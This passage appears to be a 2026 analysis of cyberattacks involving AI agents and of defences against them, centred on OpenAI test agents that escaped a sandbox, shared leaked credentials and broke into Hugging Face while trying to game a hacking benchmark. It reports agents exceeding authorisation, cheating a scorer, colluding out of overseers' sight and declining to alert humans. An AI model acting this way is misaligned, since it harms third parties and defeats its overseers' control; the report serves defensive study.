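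The break-ins therefore provide little evidence about old weaknesses, but better evidence for the fifth premise, that defenders are slower than agents. The attacker's agents compared the patched and unpatched software, tested exploits and got into a real server within four hours of starting. Once the mass campaign began, they entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. A script with a working exploit could have entered them that quickly too, so AI probably saved the most time in writing the exploit and in dealing with each network after entry.

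Once the agents were inside a network, older weaknesses could give them full control of its domain, the central system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. GreyNoise saw this happen in three ways. On some networks, the agents found powerful credentials on the PaperCut server. On others, they used two flaws from 2021 that the owners had never patched. Elsewhere, the owners had given the PaperCut server far more access than printing requires, so control of that server was enough. An organisation that was too slow to install the new patch could still have limited the damage by fixing these older problems.

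When GreyNoise last looked, the agents had gained full control at 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. GreyNoise found that the attacker often waited days before following up a break-in, so the other 97% weren't necessarily well defended. Of the 78 organisations entered in the first hour of the mass campaign, eight (about 10%) lost control of their domain, compared with at most four of the more than 300 others. Where the agents succeeded, they took between 5 and 144 minutes.

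They also collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers. Installing the patch won't protect these victims unless they also change the stolen passwords.

It isn't clear how much the attacker supervised the agents. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions." The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but for reasons GreyNoise doesn't know, they broke into servers in several of them, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil.

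### Which weaknesses the attackers used

The table sorts the campaigns by the kind of weakness involved. "Entry" means the weakness helped the attacker get in, and "inside" means the attacker used it afterwards. The table leaves out the Mexican thefts because the available account doesn't identify any weakness.

| Campaign | Leaked or weak credential | Known flaw | Unsafe setting | New flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
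| Espionage with Claude Code (Anthropic) | Inside | Unclear | Not reported | Unclear |
| FortiGate devices (AWS) | Entry and inside | Tried inside, mostly failed | Entry | None reported |
| DeepSeek operator, agent alone (Unit 42) | None reported | Tried, failed | Needed, but not found | None reported |
| DeepSeek operator, by hand (Unit 42) | Sought inside | Entry | Not reported | None reported |
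| JADEPUFFER (Clark) | Entry to the database | Entry to the first server | Entry to the database | None reported |
| Ten-hour intrusion (Cornelißen) | Inside | Unclear | Not reported | None reported |
| July campaign (Paubox) | Agents took over accounts, method not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Six-hour credential theft (SiliconANGLE) | Agents stole credentials, entry not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
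| PaperCut (GreyNoise) | Inside | Entry, and older flaws inside | Inside | Other attackers, before the patch |
| More than ten campaigns (Faisal) | Inside | Inside, entry unclear | Not reported | None reported |

Almost every campaign in the table involved credentials, more often used inside the network than to break in. Verizon found the same pattern in ordinary breaches. No campaign clearly depended on a flaw that was new when the agents used it, although the espionage campaign may have.

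By contrast, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a new flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

The table probably undercounts new flaws, because investigators can recognise a default password or a flaw from 2021 more easily than a flaw nobody has described. It still shows that attackers with AI agents have done serious damage through known weaknesses alone.

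### How far to trust the reports

Investigators mostly learn about attackers who make mistakes. The FortiGate attacker left plans and victims' data on an open server. The DeepSeek operator's agent exposed the operation by sharing the operator's entire home folder on the internet. Blackpoint, another security company, found files from the PaperCut campaign in an exposed directory. More careful attackers may also be more capable. If so, these reports understate what people can do with agents.

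The same mistakes make the reports more reliable in one respect, because investigators could read the attackers' files instead of guessing at their methods. Evidence that AI took part is weaker in other cases. For JADEPUFFER, it rests mainly on the speed and style of the commands. For the ten-hour intrusion, Unit 42 got the claim about AI from the attacker during ransom negotiations, as Cornelißen points out, and the attacker had an obvious reason to sound formidable.

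Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products, and some of their claims go beyond their evidence. Unit 42 wrote that the DeepSeek agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but a person wouldn't need hundreds of hours to check the versions of about 40 servers. Anthropic's position is different because its own model did the spying, which made the espionage report embarrassing. But the report also advertised how capable the model was, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders need such models too.

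Several reports contained errors. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Unit 42 first called the ten-hour intrusion a ransomware attack, although nobody had encrypted anything. It corrected the description the next day, but Cornelißen found that several news sites still had the original description in their headlines. According to GreyNoise's timeline, the PaperCut attacker gained full control of a domain in Australia, but its table of victims lists no such case there, so the true total may be 13 instead of 12.

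The lack of data on failed attempts is a bigger problem than any of these errors. Only Anthropic and Unit 42, in its study of the DeepSeek operator, gave the total number of targets tried, and in both cases most were not breached. The FortiGate attacker's success rate would be one in ten if they tried 6,000 devices, but one in a thousand if they tried 600,000. Either rate could make an attack worthwhile when each attempt takes little effort, but the two would imply very different things about how common weak passwords are. The successes also can't simply be added up, because different reports count devices, organisations, accounts or stolen records.

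Verizon and Anthropic jointly analyzed 793 attackers who had misused Claude, which provides a useful check on conclusions drawn from a few memorable cases. According to Paubox, the median attacker sought help with 15 documented techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Most of the malicious software they worked on did what existing programs already did, with a median of 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known precedent. The campaigns in the table are therefore typical in relying on familiar methods, even if their agents did an unusual amount alone.

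The check covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its own models, so it isn't independent of the espionage report. Verizon's study period also ended in October 2025, before nearly all the campaigns described here. And an attacker can use a new flaw to install ordinary malicious software, so a familiar technique doesn't always mean an old weakness. The analysis is good evidence that attackers seldom ask AI for new methods, but it doesn't show what share of their victims had old passwords or missing patches.

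An incident responder at Unit 42 likewise expects attackers to keep using AI mainly to speed up the existing stages of an attack, and considers fully autonomous attacks an emerging capability. That fits most of the evidence up to the autumn of 2026. People still chose the goals and often provided the initial access, and the DeepSeek operator got better results by hand. The PaperCut campaign came closest to an exception, since its agents did most of the work from writing the exploit to taking over domains.

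## AI agents that used exposed credentials without being told to

In each campaign above, a person wanted to break into something. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies while their operators were only trying to train or test them. The best documented case is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where leaked credentials played a part throughout.

Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let outsiders read the agents' recorded reasoning. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models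 involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators warn that these agents made errors and may have judged the attackers too kindly, so METR's counts are rough.

### The first exposed tokens

Agents at OpenAI used strangers' credentials two months before the July break-in. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't find. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and searched there, using an access token that a Hugging Face user had exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository (a storage space for code or data) and a relay for reaching other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the break-in.

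OpenAI had given internet access to the agent looking for the protein file, and someone else had left the token publicly accessible, so the agent didn't have to defeat any security.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team noticed in May that agents were going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff let the test continue.

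### From 14 credentials to 41 servers

Starting on 8 July, some of the agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They had also found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI hadn't intended. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents joined this exchange of messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

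The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the solutions. METR thinks most were more interested in how the test was scored, because they believed their own tasks were impossible and wanted to fool the scorer.

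On the morning of 9 July, an agent found a promising dataset on Hugging Face that its owner shared only on request. It asked the other agents whether any of them had Hugging Face credentials. The next day another agent found 14 in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed it to upload files, and shared them. METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14, but one would have been enough for what followed.

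| Time (UTC) | What the agents obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 18:14 | Login for a user's account at another online service | Exposed in public |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 Hugging Face user credentials | Exposed in public |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems | A server, through a new flaw |
| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to Hugging Face's private network | Systems they had already entered |
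| 12 July, 16:18 | Database credentials, messaging tokens and dozens of keys to other companies' services | Systems they had already entered |

The 14 credentials gave the agents only the access of ordinary users, and gaining more took skill. One agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return some of its files, including internal credentials. Later that day, agents used another flaw to run their own commands, eventually on 41 of the company's production servers.

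After that, the attack proceeded much like those directed by people. The agents collected credentials on each system and tried them on the next. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They used the private network key to get past the protection around Hugging Face's source code and copied four private repositories. Limited permissions stopped them in places. One agent took temporary credentials from a server and tried to use them more widely, but Hugging Face's systems denied it access to most resources beyond that machine.

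The agents ran much of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left accessible without a login. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* reports that the agents also used exposed credentials at four or more other services to store and relay data.

On 19 July, agents used a public exploit for a recently disclosed flaw to take full control of one of OpenAI's own machines. The same day, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. Agents can therefore expose credentials as well as use ones that are already exposed.

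### What the agents took

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, told the magazine that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it requested only a simulation.

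The agents opened no customer content except five datasets that appear to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The damage was small mainly because the agents had a limited goal. They had credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services and internal messages, and a thief or spy with the same access could have done far more harm.

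Agents had worked out early on how to generate the flags that prove success in ExploitGym. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they didn't simply submit them. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

### The agents' doubts about authorisation

The agents' reasoning shows that many knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for signs of this in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and often found them. It found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

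Doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another expressed concern about a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It left the servers alone but kept using other credentials without authorization. A few agents refused to take part. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI as saying they "walked away".

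In one case the agents did respect a limit. An agent found that it could send email from the Modal customer's application and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. When it consulted the other agents, one objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was the same one that found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the dataset that made the company's server reveal its files. It apparently considered deceiving a person worse than using a stranger's token, but one exchange isn't enough to show how common that attitude was.

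Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. METR paraphrases one as wondering whether to report the exposed credentials and deciding that this wasn't its task.

### Whether revoking the credentials would have prevented the breach

Cancelling the 14 exposed credentials on 9 July would have removed the only way in that the agents are known to have had at that point. The attack began with an uploaded dataset, so the agents needed an account that could upload files. They tried to create their own accounts, but OpenAI saw no sign that they succeeded, and Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots.

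But the agents might have found other credentials. Agents had come across exposed Hugging Face tokens twice in May, in unrelated work. About 26 hours passed between the first request for credentials and the discovery of the 14, which suggests that credentials weren't exposed everywhere. However, METR reports that the agent that took up the search found working credentials quickly, so a second search might also have been short.

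The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July. At about 01:30 the next morning, many of them stopped running, including all 11 that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not determine why. If the agents had needed ten more hours to find a usable account, and everything else had taken as long as it did, most of them would have stopped before the first command ran. The remaining agents might still have succeeded.

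Delay also gives defenders time. Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Cancelling most of the 14 credentials would have achieved little. If each owner independently had a 90% chance of cancelling in time, the chance of all 14 doing so would have been 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. Real owners do worse, since most secrets leaked in public code still work years later. But all 14 were Hugging Face credentials in a dataset hosted on Hugging Face, so the company could in principle have found and cancelled them together.

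Revoking the exposed credentials would not have fixed the flaws in Hugging Face's servers. A human attacker would have gained almost nothing from the credentials, because they could have opened a free account and uploaded the same dataset. The credentials mattered here because these agents were bad at opening accounts, which people find easy.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July by revoking their tokens, but most of the agents involved had already stopped by then. The transcripts show some of them discovering that their tokens no longer worked, and one told the others.

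Cancelling only the 14 credentials would probably have delayed the breach, perhaps long enough to prevent it. Cancelling every exposed Hugging Face token would have been much more likely to prevent it, because the agents would have needed to create an account or find another way to upload files. Neither measure would have protected the company from a later attacker who found the same flaws.

### Other incidents in 2026

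OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reported that four were Australian government bodies. OpenAI was still going through about 50 petabytes of data. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that some models had "used internet access in unintended ways". A notification doesn't necessarily mean a break-in, and OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face case the most severe it had found.

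Some of the activity involved neglected websites, which give agents an opportunity much as forgotten passwords do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* describes a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents there. The agents had been trading answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

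Government websites were affected too. The October Axios article *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* reported on findings by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, and the security company Corridor. One of the agents had been looking for old divorce records.

TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed one or more similar incidents within a few weeks in July and August. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

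*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. The misconfiguration, which was on the testers' side, let the models reach real systems before any weakness in the victims' security mattered. In most of the summer's incidents that Martin reviewed, models got in by basic means, such as exposed credentials. OpenAI's agents were therefore unusual in how many of them worked together, but apparently not in their use of old weaknesses.

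The models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation may excuse some of this behaviour, but probably not all of it. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

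### Unintended use and misuse

An AI agent is misused when a person directs it to do harm. This section covers unintended use, in which the operator wants something harmless and the agent breaks into a system to get it. In one case, someone wanted a protein file and an agent used a stranger's token to look for it.

Many safeguards are designed to stop people from deliberately misusing AI. An AI company can refuse criminal requests, check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts. These measures don't help when an honest customer makes an innocent request and the agent uses a credential it finds in public to carry it out.

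Unintended use depends on how often agents meet an obstacle, how often they find a credential that gets them past it, and how often they then use it. For independent agents,

expected cases = number of runs × chance of an obstacle × chance of finding a working credential × chance of using it

Invented figures of a million runs, 1%, 5% and 2% give 10 cases. In the formula, the 5% is opportunity and the 2% is inclination. Halving either one halves the number of cases, so people who clean up leaked credentials reduce the risk from badly behaved agents even if they know nothing about AI.

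OpenAI found that an agent could be more likely to join the attack when its task was harder and when it reasoned more. Developers can also make agents more inclined to misbehave without meaning to. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, because this sometimes helped them succeed and the training rewarded success.

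It is even worse to assume that agents act independently. At Hugging Face, one agent found the credentials and hundreds of agents benefited. Sharing also reduced the skill each agent needed. Most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also used exposed credentials, and one of them repeated the attack on Hugging Face's servers after other agents had shown how to do it.

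The law doesn't fit these cases well either. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. The worm's author released it deliberately, but nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face, and the act's main offences require intentional access.

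### The reply that normal safeguards were off

OpenAI's main reply is that it had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, so they were not running as its products do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its models normally run with. With these in place, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked.

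This is good evidence that agents' inclination to use exposed credentials without being told to depends heavily on how a company sets them up, and that the July incident is a poor guide to what a typical customer's agent will do. It also suggests that capable agents don't have to behave this way.

A hundredfold reduction still leaves some cases if there are enough runs. In the example above, it would lower the expected rate from 10 per million runs to 10 per 100 million. Most everyday tasks are far less likely than an impossible hacking test to lead an agent to break rules, so the true rate may be much lower, but it isn't zero. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a case outside testing in which an Australian man's AI assistant hacked a system after he asked it to book a place in a sold-out fitness class.

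Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. An attacker could do the same to avoid the protections around OpenAI's products.

The reply also doesn't cover models that companies use only internally. The research model behind most of the July activity was never meant for release, so OpenAI's product safeguards would not have applied to it. Developers will keep running such models with fewer restrictions because they need to know what their systems can do. OpenAI has since isolated these tests more strictly and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. Staff who receive a serious alert now have 30 minutes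 to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

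## Reducing the stock of usable weaknesses

A simple model shows how much smaller the stock of weaknesses would get if people added fewer of them or removed them faster.

### Inflow and removal

Suppose developers leak F working secrets a year and owners cancel them at a yearly rate r. The stock S then changes at the rate

dS/dt = F − rS

The stock of leaked secrets that still work, S, stops changing when cancellations match new leaks. This happens at S = F/r, where F is the number of secrets leaked each year and r is the fraction of the stock cancelled each year. With 10 million new leaks a year, the stock settles at 100 million if r = 0.1 and at 20 million if r = 0.5. The average secret keeps working for ten years after it leaks in the first case and two years in the second.

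The table starts from a stock of 100 million, with r = 0.1, and shows what happens if people leak fewer secrets or cancel them faster.

| Change | Stock after five years | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer leaks | 96 million | 90 million |
| Half as many leaks | 80 million | 50 million |
| Removal rate doubled to 0.2 | 68 million | 50 million |
| Removal rate raised to 0.5 | 27 million | 20 million |

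Halving the number of new leaks and doubling the removal rate eventually lead to the same stock of usable secrets, but faster removal gets there sooner because it also works on secrets that have already leaked. It may also be easier, because halving the leaks would mean changing the habits of millions of developers, while a removal rate of 0.2 a year would still leave the average leaked secret usable for five years.

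Real removal rates aren't constant. Comparing the groups from 2022 to 2025 in GitGuardian's data suggests that owners cancel about 23% of working secrets within months and then roughly 6% of the rest each year, though the one group tested twice lost 8%. If 10 million secrets leaked each year, 7.7 million would remain after the early cancellations, and at 6% a year the stock would settle at about 7.7 million / 0.06 = 128 million. If owners promptly cancelled half of all newly leaked secrets and the later rate stayed at 6%, the stock would settle at about 83 million. Doubling the later rate to 12% instead would reduce it to 64 million. Responding faster to new leaks therefore isn't enough unless owners also cancel older secrets.

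If leaks keep growing as they did in 2025, the stock of usable secrets will grow too unless removal keeps speeding up. The model counts all secrets equally, although cancelling one administrator's key can matter more than cancelling a million keys to test systems.

### Cancelling credentials or letting them expire

With automatic revocation, the service that issued a key cancels it as soon as a scanner finds it in public, without waiting for the owner. This weakens the argument's first premise, that the stock of usable weaknesses is large and lasts. The evidence for automatic revocation is mostly that warning owners works badly. When Demir and colleagues warned the owners of exposed keys, the owners cancelled only 26% of the keys within two weeks.

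Revocation also helps after a break-in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential rotation (replacing all of an organisation's credentials at once) among the measures that worked.

Automatic revocation can also break programs that rely on the key, which is why many owners don't cancel leaked keys themselves. It cannot cover every leak either. Software cannot test 46% of the critical secrets that GitGuardian finds, such as private keys and ordinary passwords, and many of these have no outside issuer to cancel them. About 28% of incidents begin in chat and other office tools, which scanners of public code don't cover.

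Credentials that expire within minutes or hours weaken the same premise, even if nobody notices the leak. If 10 million leaked each year and each worked for one hour, only about 1,100 would work at any moment. Attackers would also have to act quickly. The PaperCut attacker often waited days before following up a break-in, and such credentials would have expired by then.

An intruder who controls a machine can often collect its next credential when the old one expires. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, describes how the agents at Hugging Face read a server's own access token and requested others from inside the network. An agent can also do a lot in an hour. Unit 42 saw one run 800 commands in 140 minutes, or about 340 an hour.

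### Passkeys and second login factors

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that normally stays on the user's device or in their password manager. The website stores only a matching public key, which can check a login but can't be used to make one. A thief who breaches the site therefore gets nothing to log in with, and a fake login page can't collect the passkey, which works only on the genuine site. If a site still uses passwords, requiring a second factor means that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

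Requiring a second factor or extra checks at login makes leaked passwords much less useful, even if nobody changes them. The FortiGate attacker depended on owners who hadn't required a second factor, and Google's extra checks stop most thieves who have only a password.

Login checks that require a person to respond, such as a phone prompt, don't protect a session stolen after login. They also do little for the secrets that programs use, because an unattended program can't answer a prompt. An account is also only as safe as its recovery process, and an intruder may still be able to persuade a helpdesk to reset it.

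### Patching in order of risk

Organisations could keep up better if they concentrated on the flaws attackers are likely to use. This weakens the fifth premise, that defenders are slower than agents. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. A defender who knew in advance which flaws attackers would use could postpone fixing the rest, nearly 99% of the total.

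The US government adopted this approach in June 2026. CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to sort flaws by four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate the whole exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the system, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether somebody has already broken in. According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, less urgent flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months. The least urgent can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

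CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait until the next upgrade. That is encouraging, but former CISA official Tod Beardsley expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

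CISA lists a flaw only after someone has attacked it, and the list omits many exploited flaws. The method also assumes that attackers will keep ignoring the flaws they ignore now. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, more cautiously tells providers to assume that an exploit can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. Because the four questions deal with one flaw at a time, an agency may also postpone fixing a flaw deep inside its network that an intruder needs to complete an attack path.

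### Closing paths and retiring devices

The fourth premise is that agents can combine minor weaknesses. Closing attack paths makes this harder. To close them, an organisation looks for the permission, saved password or network connection that several paths share and removes it. In the ten-hour intrusion, a limit of this kind kept the attacker from planting a back door.

CISA's rules also allow for ways to reduce the danger other than patching. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can change its deadline by taking the system off the internet. But each new server or permission may open another path for attackers, and nobody can close it until they know it exists.

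Flaws in unsupported devices limit how far the stock can fall, because they are almost never removed until somebody replaces or disconnects the device. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* describes a second directive, which covers routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network. Agencies had three months to make an inventory and have a year to remove devices that were already out of support. CISA's fact sheet, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), is dated 5 February, so the year runs out in early 2027. The security training organisation SANS called the timetable generous given the current threat. It is still much stricter than what private owners face, and they have little reason to replace an old router that works.

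### Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, with some advantages. They can give an agent their source code, a list of their machines and permission to look everywhere, while an attacker's agent has to work out most of this from outside. Repairs also last, because once the maker fixes a flaw that an agent has found, attackers can no longer use it against any customer who installs the update.

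Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who is now an investor, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, disagreed in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). He thinks AI makes attacks much easier and is "not quite as good" at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

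The difference may come more from the tasks than from the models. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence and needs only one exploit that works. A defender's patch has to work on every customer's machine without breaking anything else, so people usually want to check it.

Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in open-source software has published the most detailed figures. By 2 November 2026, it had 37,966 candidate flaws, counting every crash or suspected flaw its models produced (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. A post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) preserves the programme's May figures, so readers can see how the backlog changed between May and November.

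| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed a larger share of the reported flaws over time, yet the number without a known patch tripled to 4,458. Some of these aren't real, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review. Others were too recent for anyone to expect a fix. The totals aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026), but that change lowered the November total, so it can't explain the growth.

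VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) more harshly calls the results a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that runs its own AI search for flaws, shows that this misreads the data. The 217 are only the flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck's own count of 442 catalogue entries credited to Anthropic also suggests that 217 is too low.

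VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the reports are better supported. The maintainers of cURL rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. The 94.2% figure doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the sixth of candidates that outside firms reviewed and counts as correct both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. KIberblick also cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Claude's ratings would therefore give volunteers little help in deciding what to do first.

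Checking AI findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. KIberblick, which also checks each finding first, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. That is far above Anthropic's 12%, but KIberblick worked with only 15 projects, so it hasn't shown that the method works at a larger scale.

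Companies with paid staff have fixed flaws much faster. According to Qualys, Microsoft repaired more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that the software company Red Hat had fixed 400 flaws in open-source components by early October. The bottleneck then moves to the customers, who have to install all those updates.

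A fix can also fail to reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses flaws that developers have repaired in a project's main code but not in the versions people run. Finding these gaps has gone from very hard to very easy, for defenders and presumably for attackers too.

AI can similarly help with exposed secrets. A company could have a model search its own messages for passwords, as Carlini and colleagues did with Enron's emails. This would find passwords leaked outside program code, but someone would still have to replace each one and repair whatever the change broke.

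AI has also helped defenders notice attacks. Hugging Face first found the intrusion when a language model that sorted security alerts connected signals that separate rules might have missed. The Cloud Security Alliance concluded from the case that basic security hygiene can't stop autonomous agents on its own. That is fair, since the agents also used new flaws, but hygiene could still have left them fewer credentials to collect.

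### Patches that cause outages

Faster patching creates risks of its own. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the NSA, among others. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells AI security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this is "itself a source of failure".

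Evidence that security patches caused these outages is limited. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Some systems did not restart properly afterwards. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Government officials said there was no indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

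Whether to skip testing is a trade-off. An owner should install a patch at once if

chance of an attack during testing × loss from the attack > added chance of a failure × cost of the failure

Suppose an attack would cost $1 million, an outage would cost $100,000, and skipping the tests adds a 5% chance of an outage. Skipping them then has an expected cost of $5,000. If a machine on the open internet has a 2% chance of being attacked during the testing period, waiting has an expected cost of $20,000, so the owner should patch immediately. If an internal machine has a 0.1% chance, waiting has an expected cost of only $1,000, so the owner should test first. Patching everything in three days would therefore be a mistake, which is another reason to patch in order of risk.

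### Organisations without staff

All these remedies need people to carry them out. A large bank can hire people to map attack paths and test patches, but a village school may have one technician who visits once a week. Better AI tools help the school only if someone there can act on their findings. The same is true of open-source projects. Anthropic wrote in May, in a passage quoted on longform.social, that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

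The most promising remedies for such organisations are those that require no effort from them. A service can cancel an exposed key, a manufacturer can turn on automatic updates before shipping a device, and a cloud provider can patch one system for thousands of customers. But a bad update or a break-in at the cloud provider then affects all of those customers at once.

### Who should pay

Owners of insecure systems often don't bear the full cost of an attack. In the example above, suppose $900,000 of the $1 million loss falls on other people, such as customers whose records the attacker steals. The owner's expected loss is then $2,000 from waiting and $5,000 from patching, so the owner sensibly waits. When everyone's losses are counted, waiting has an expected cost $15,000 higher than patching.

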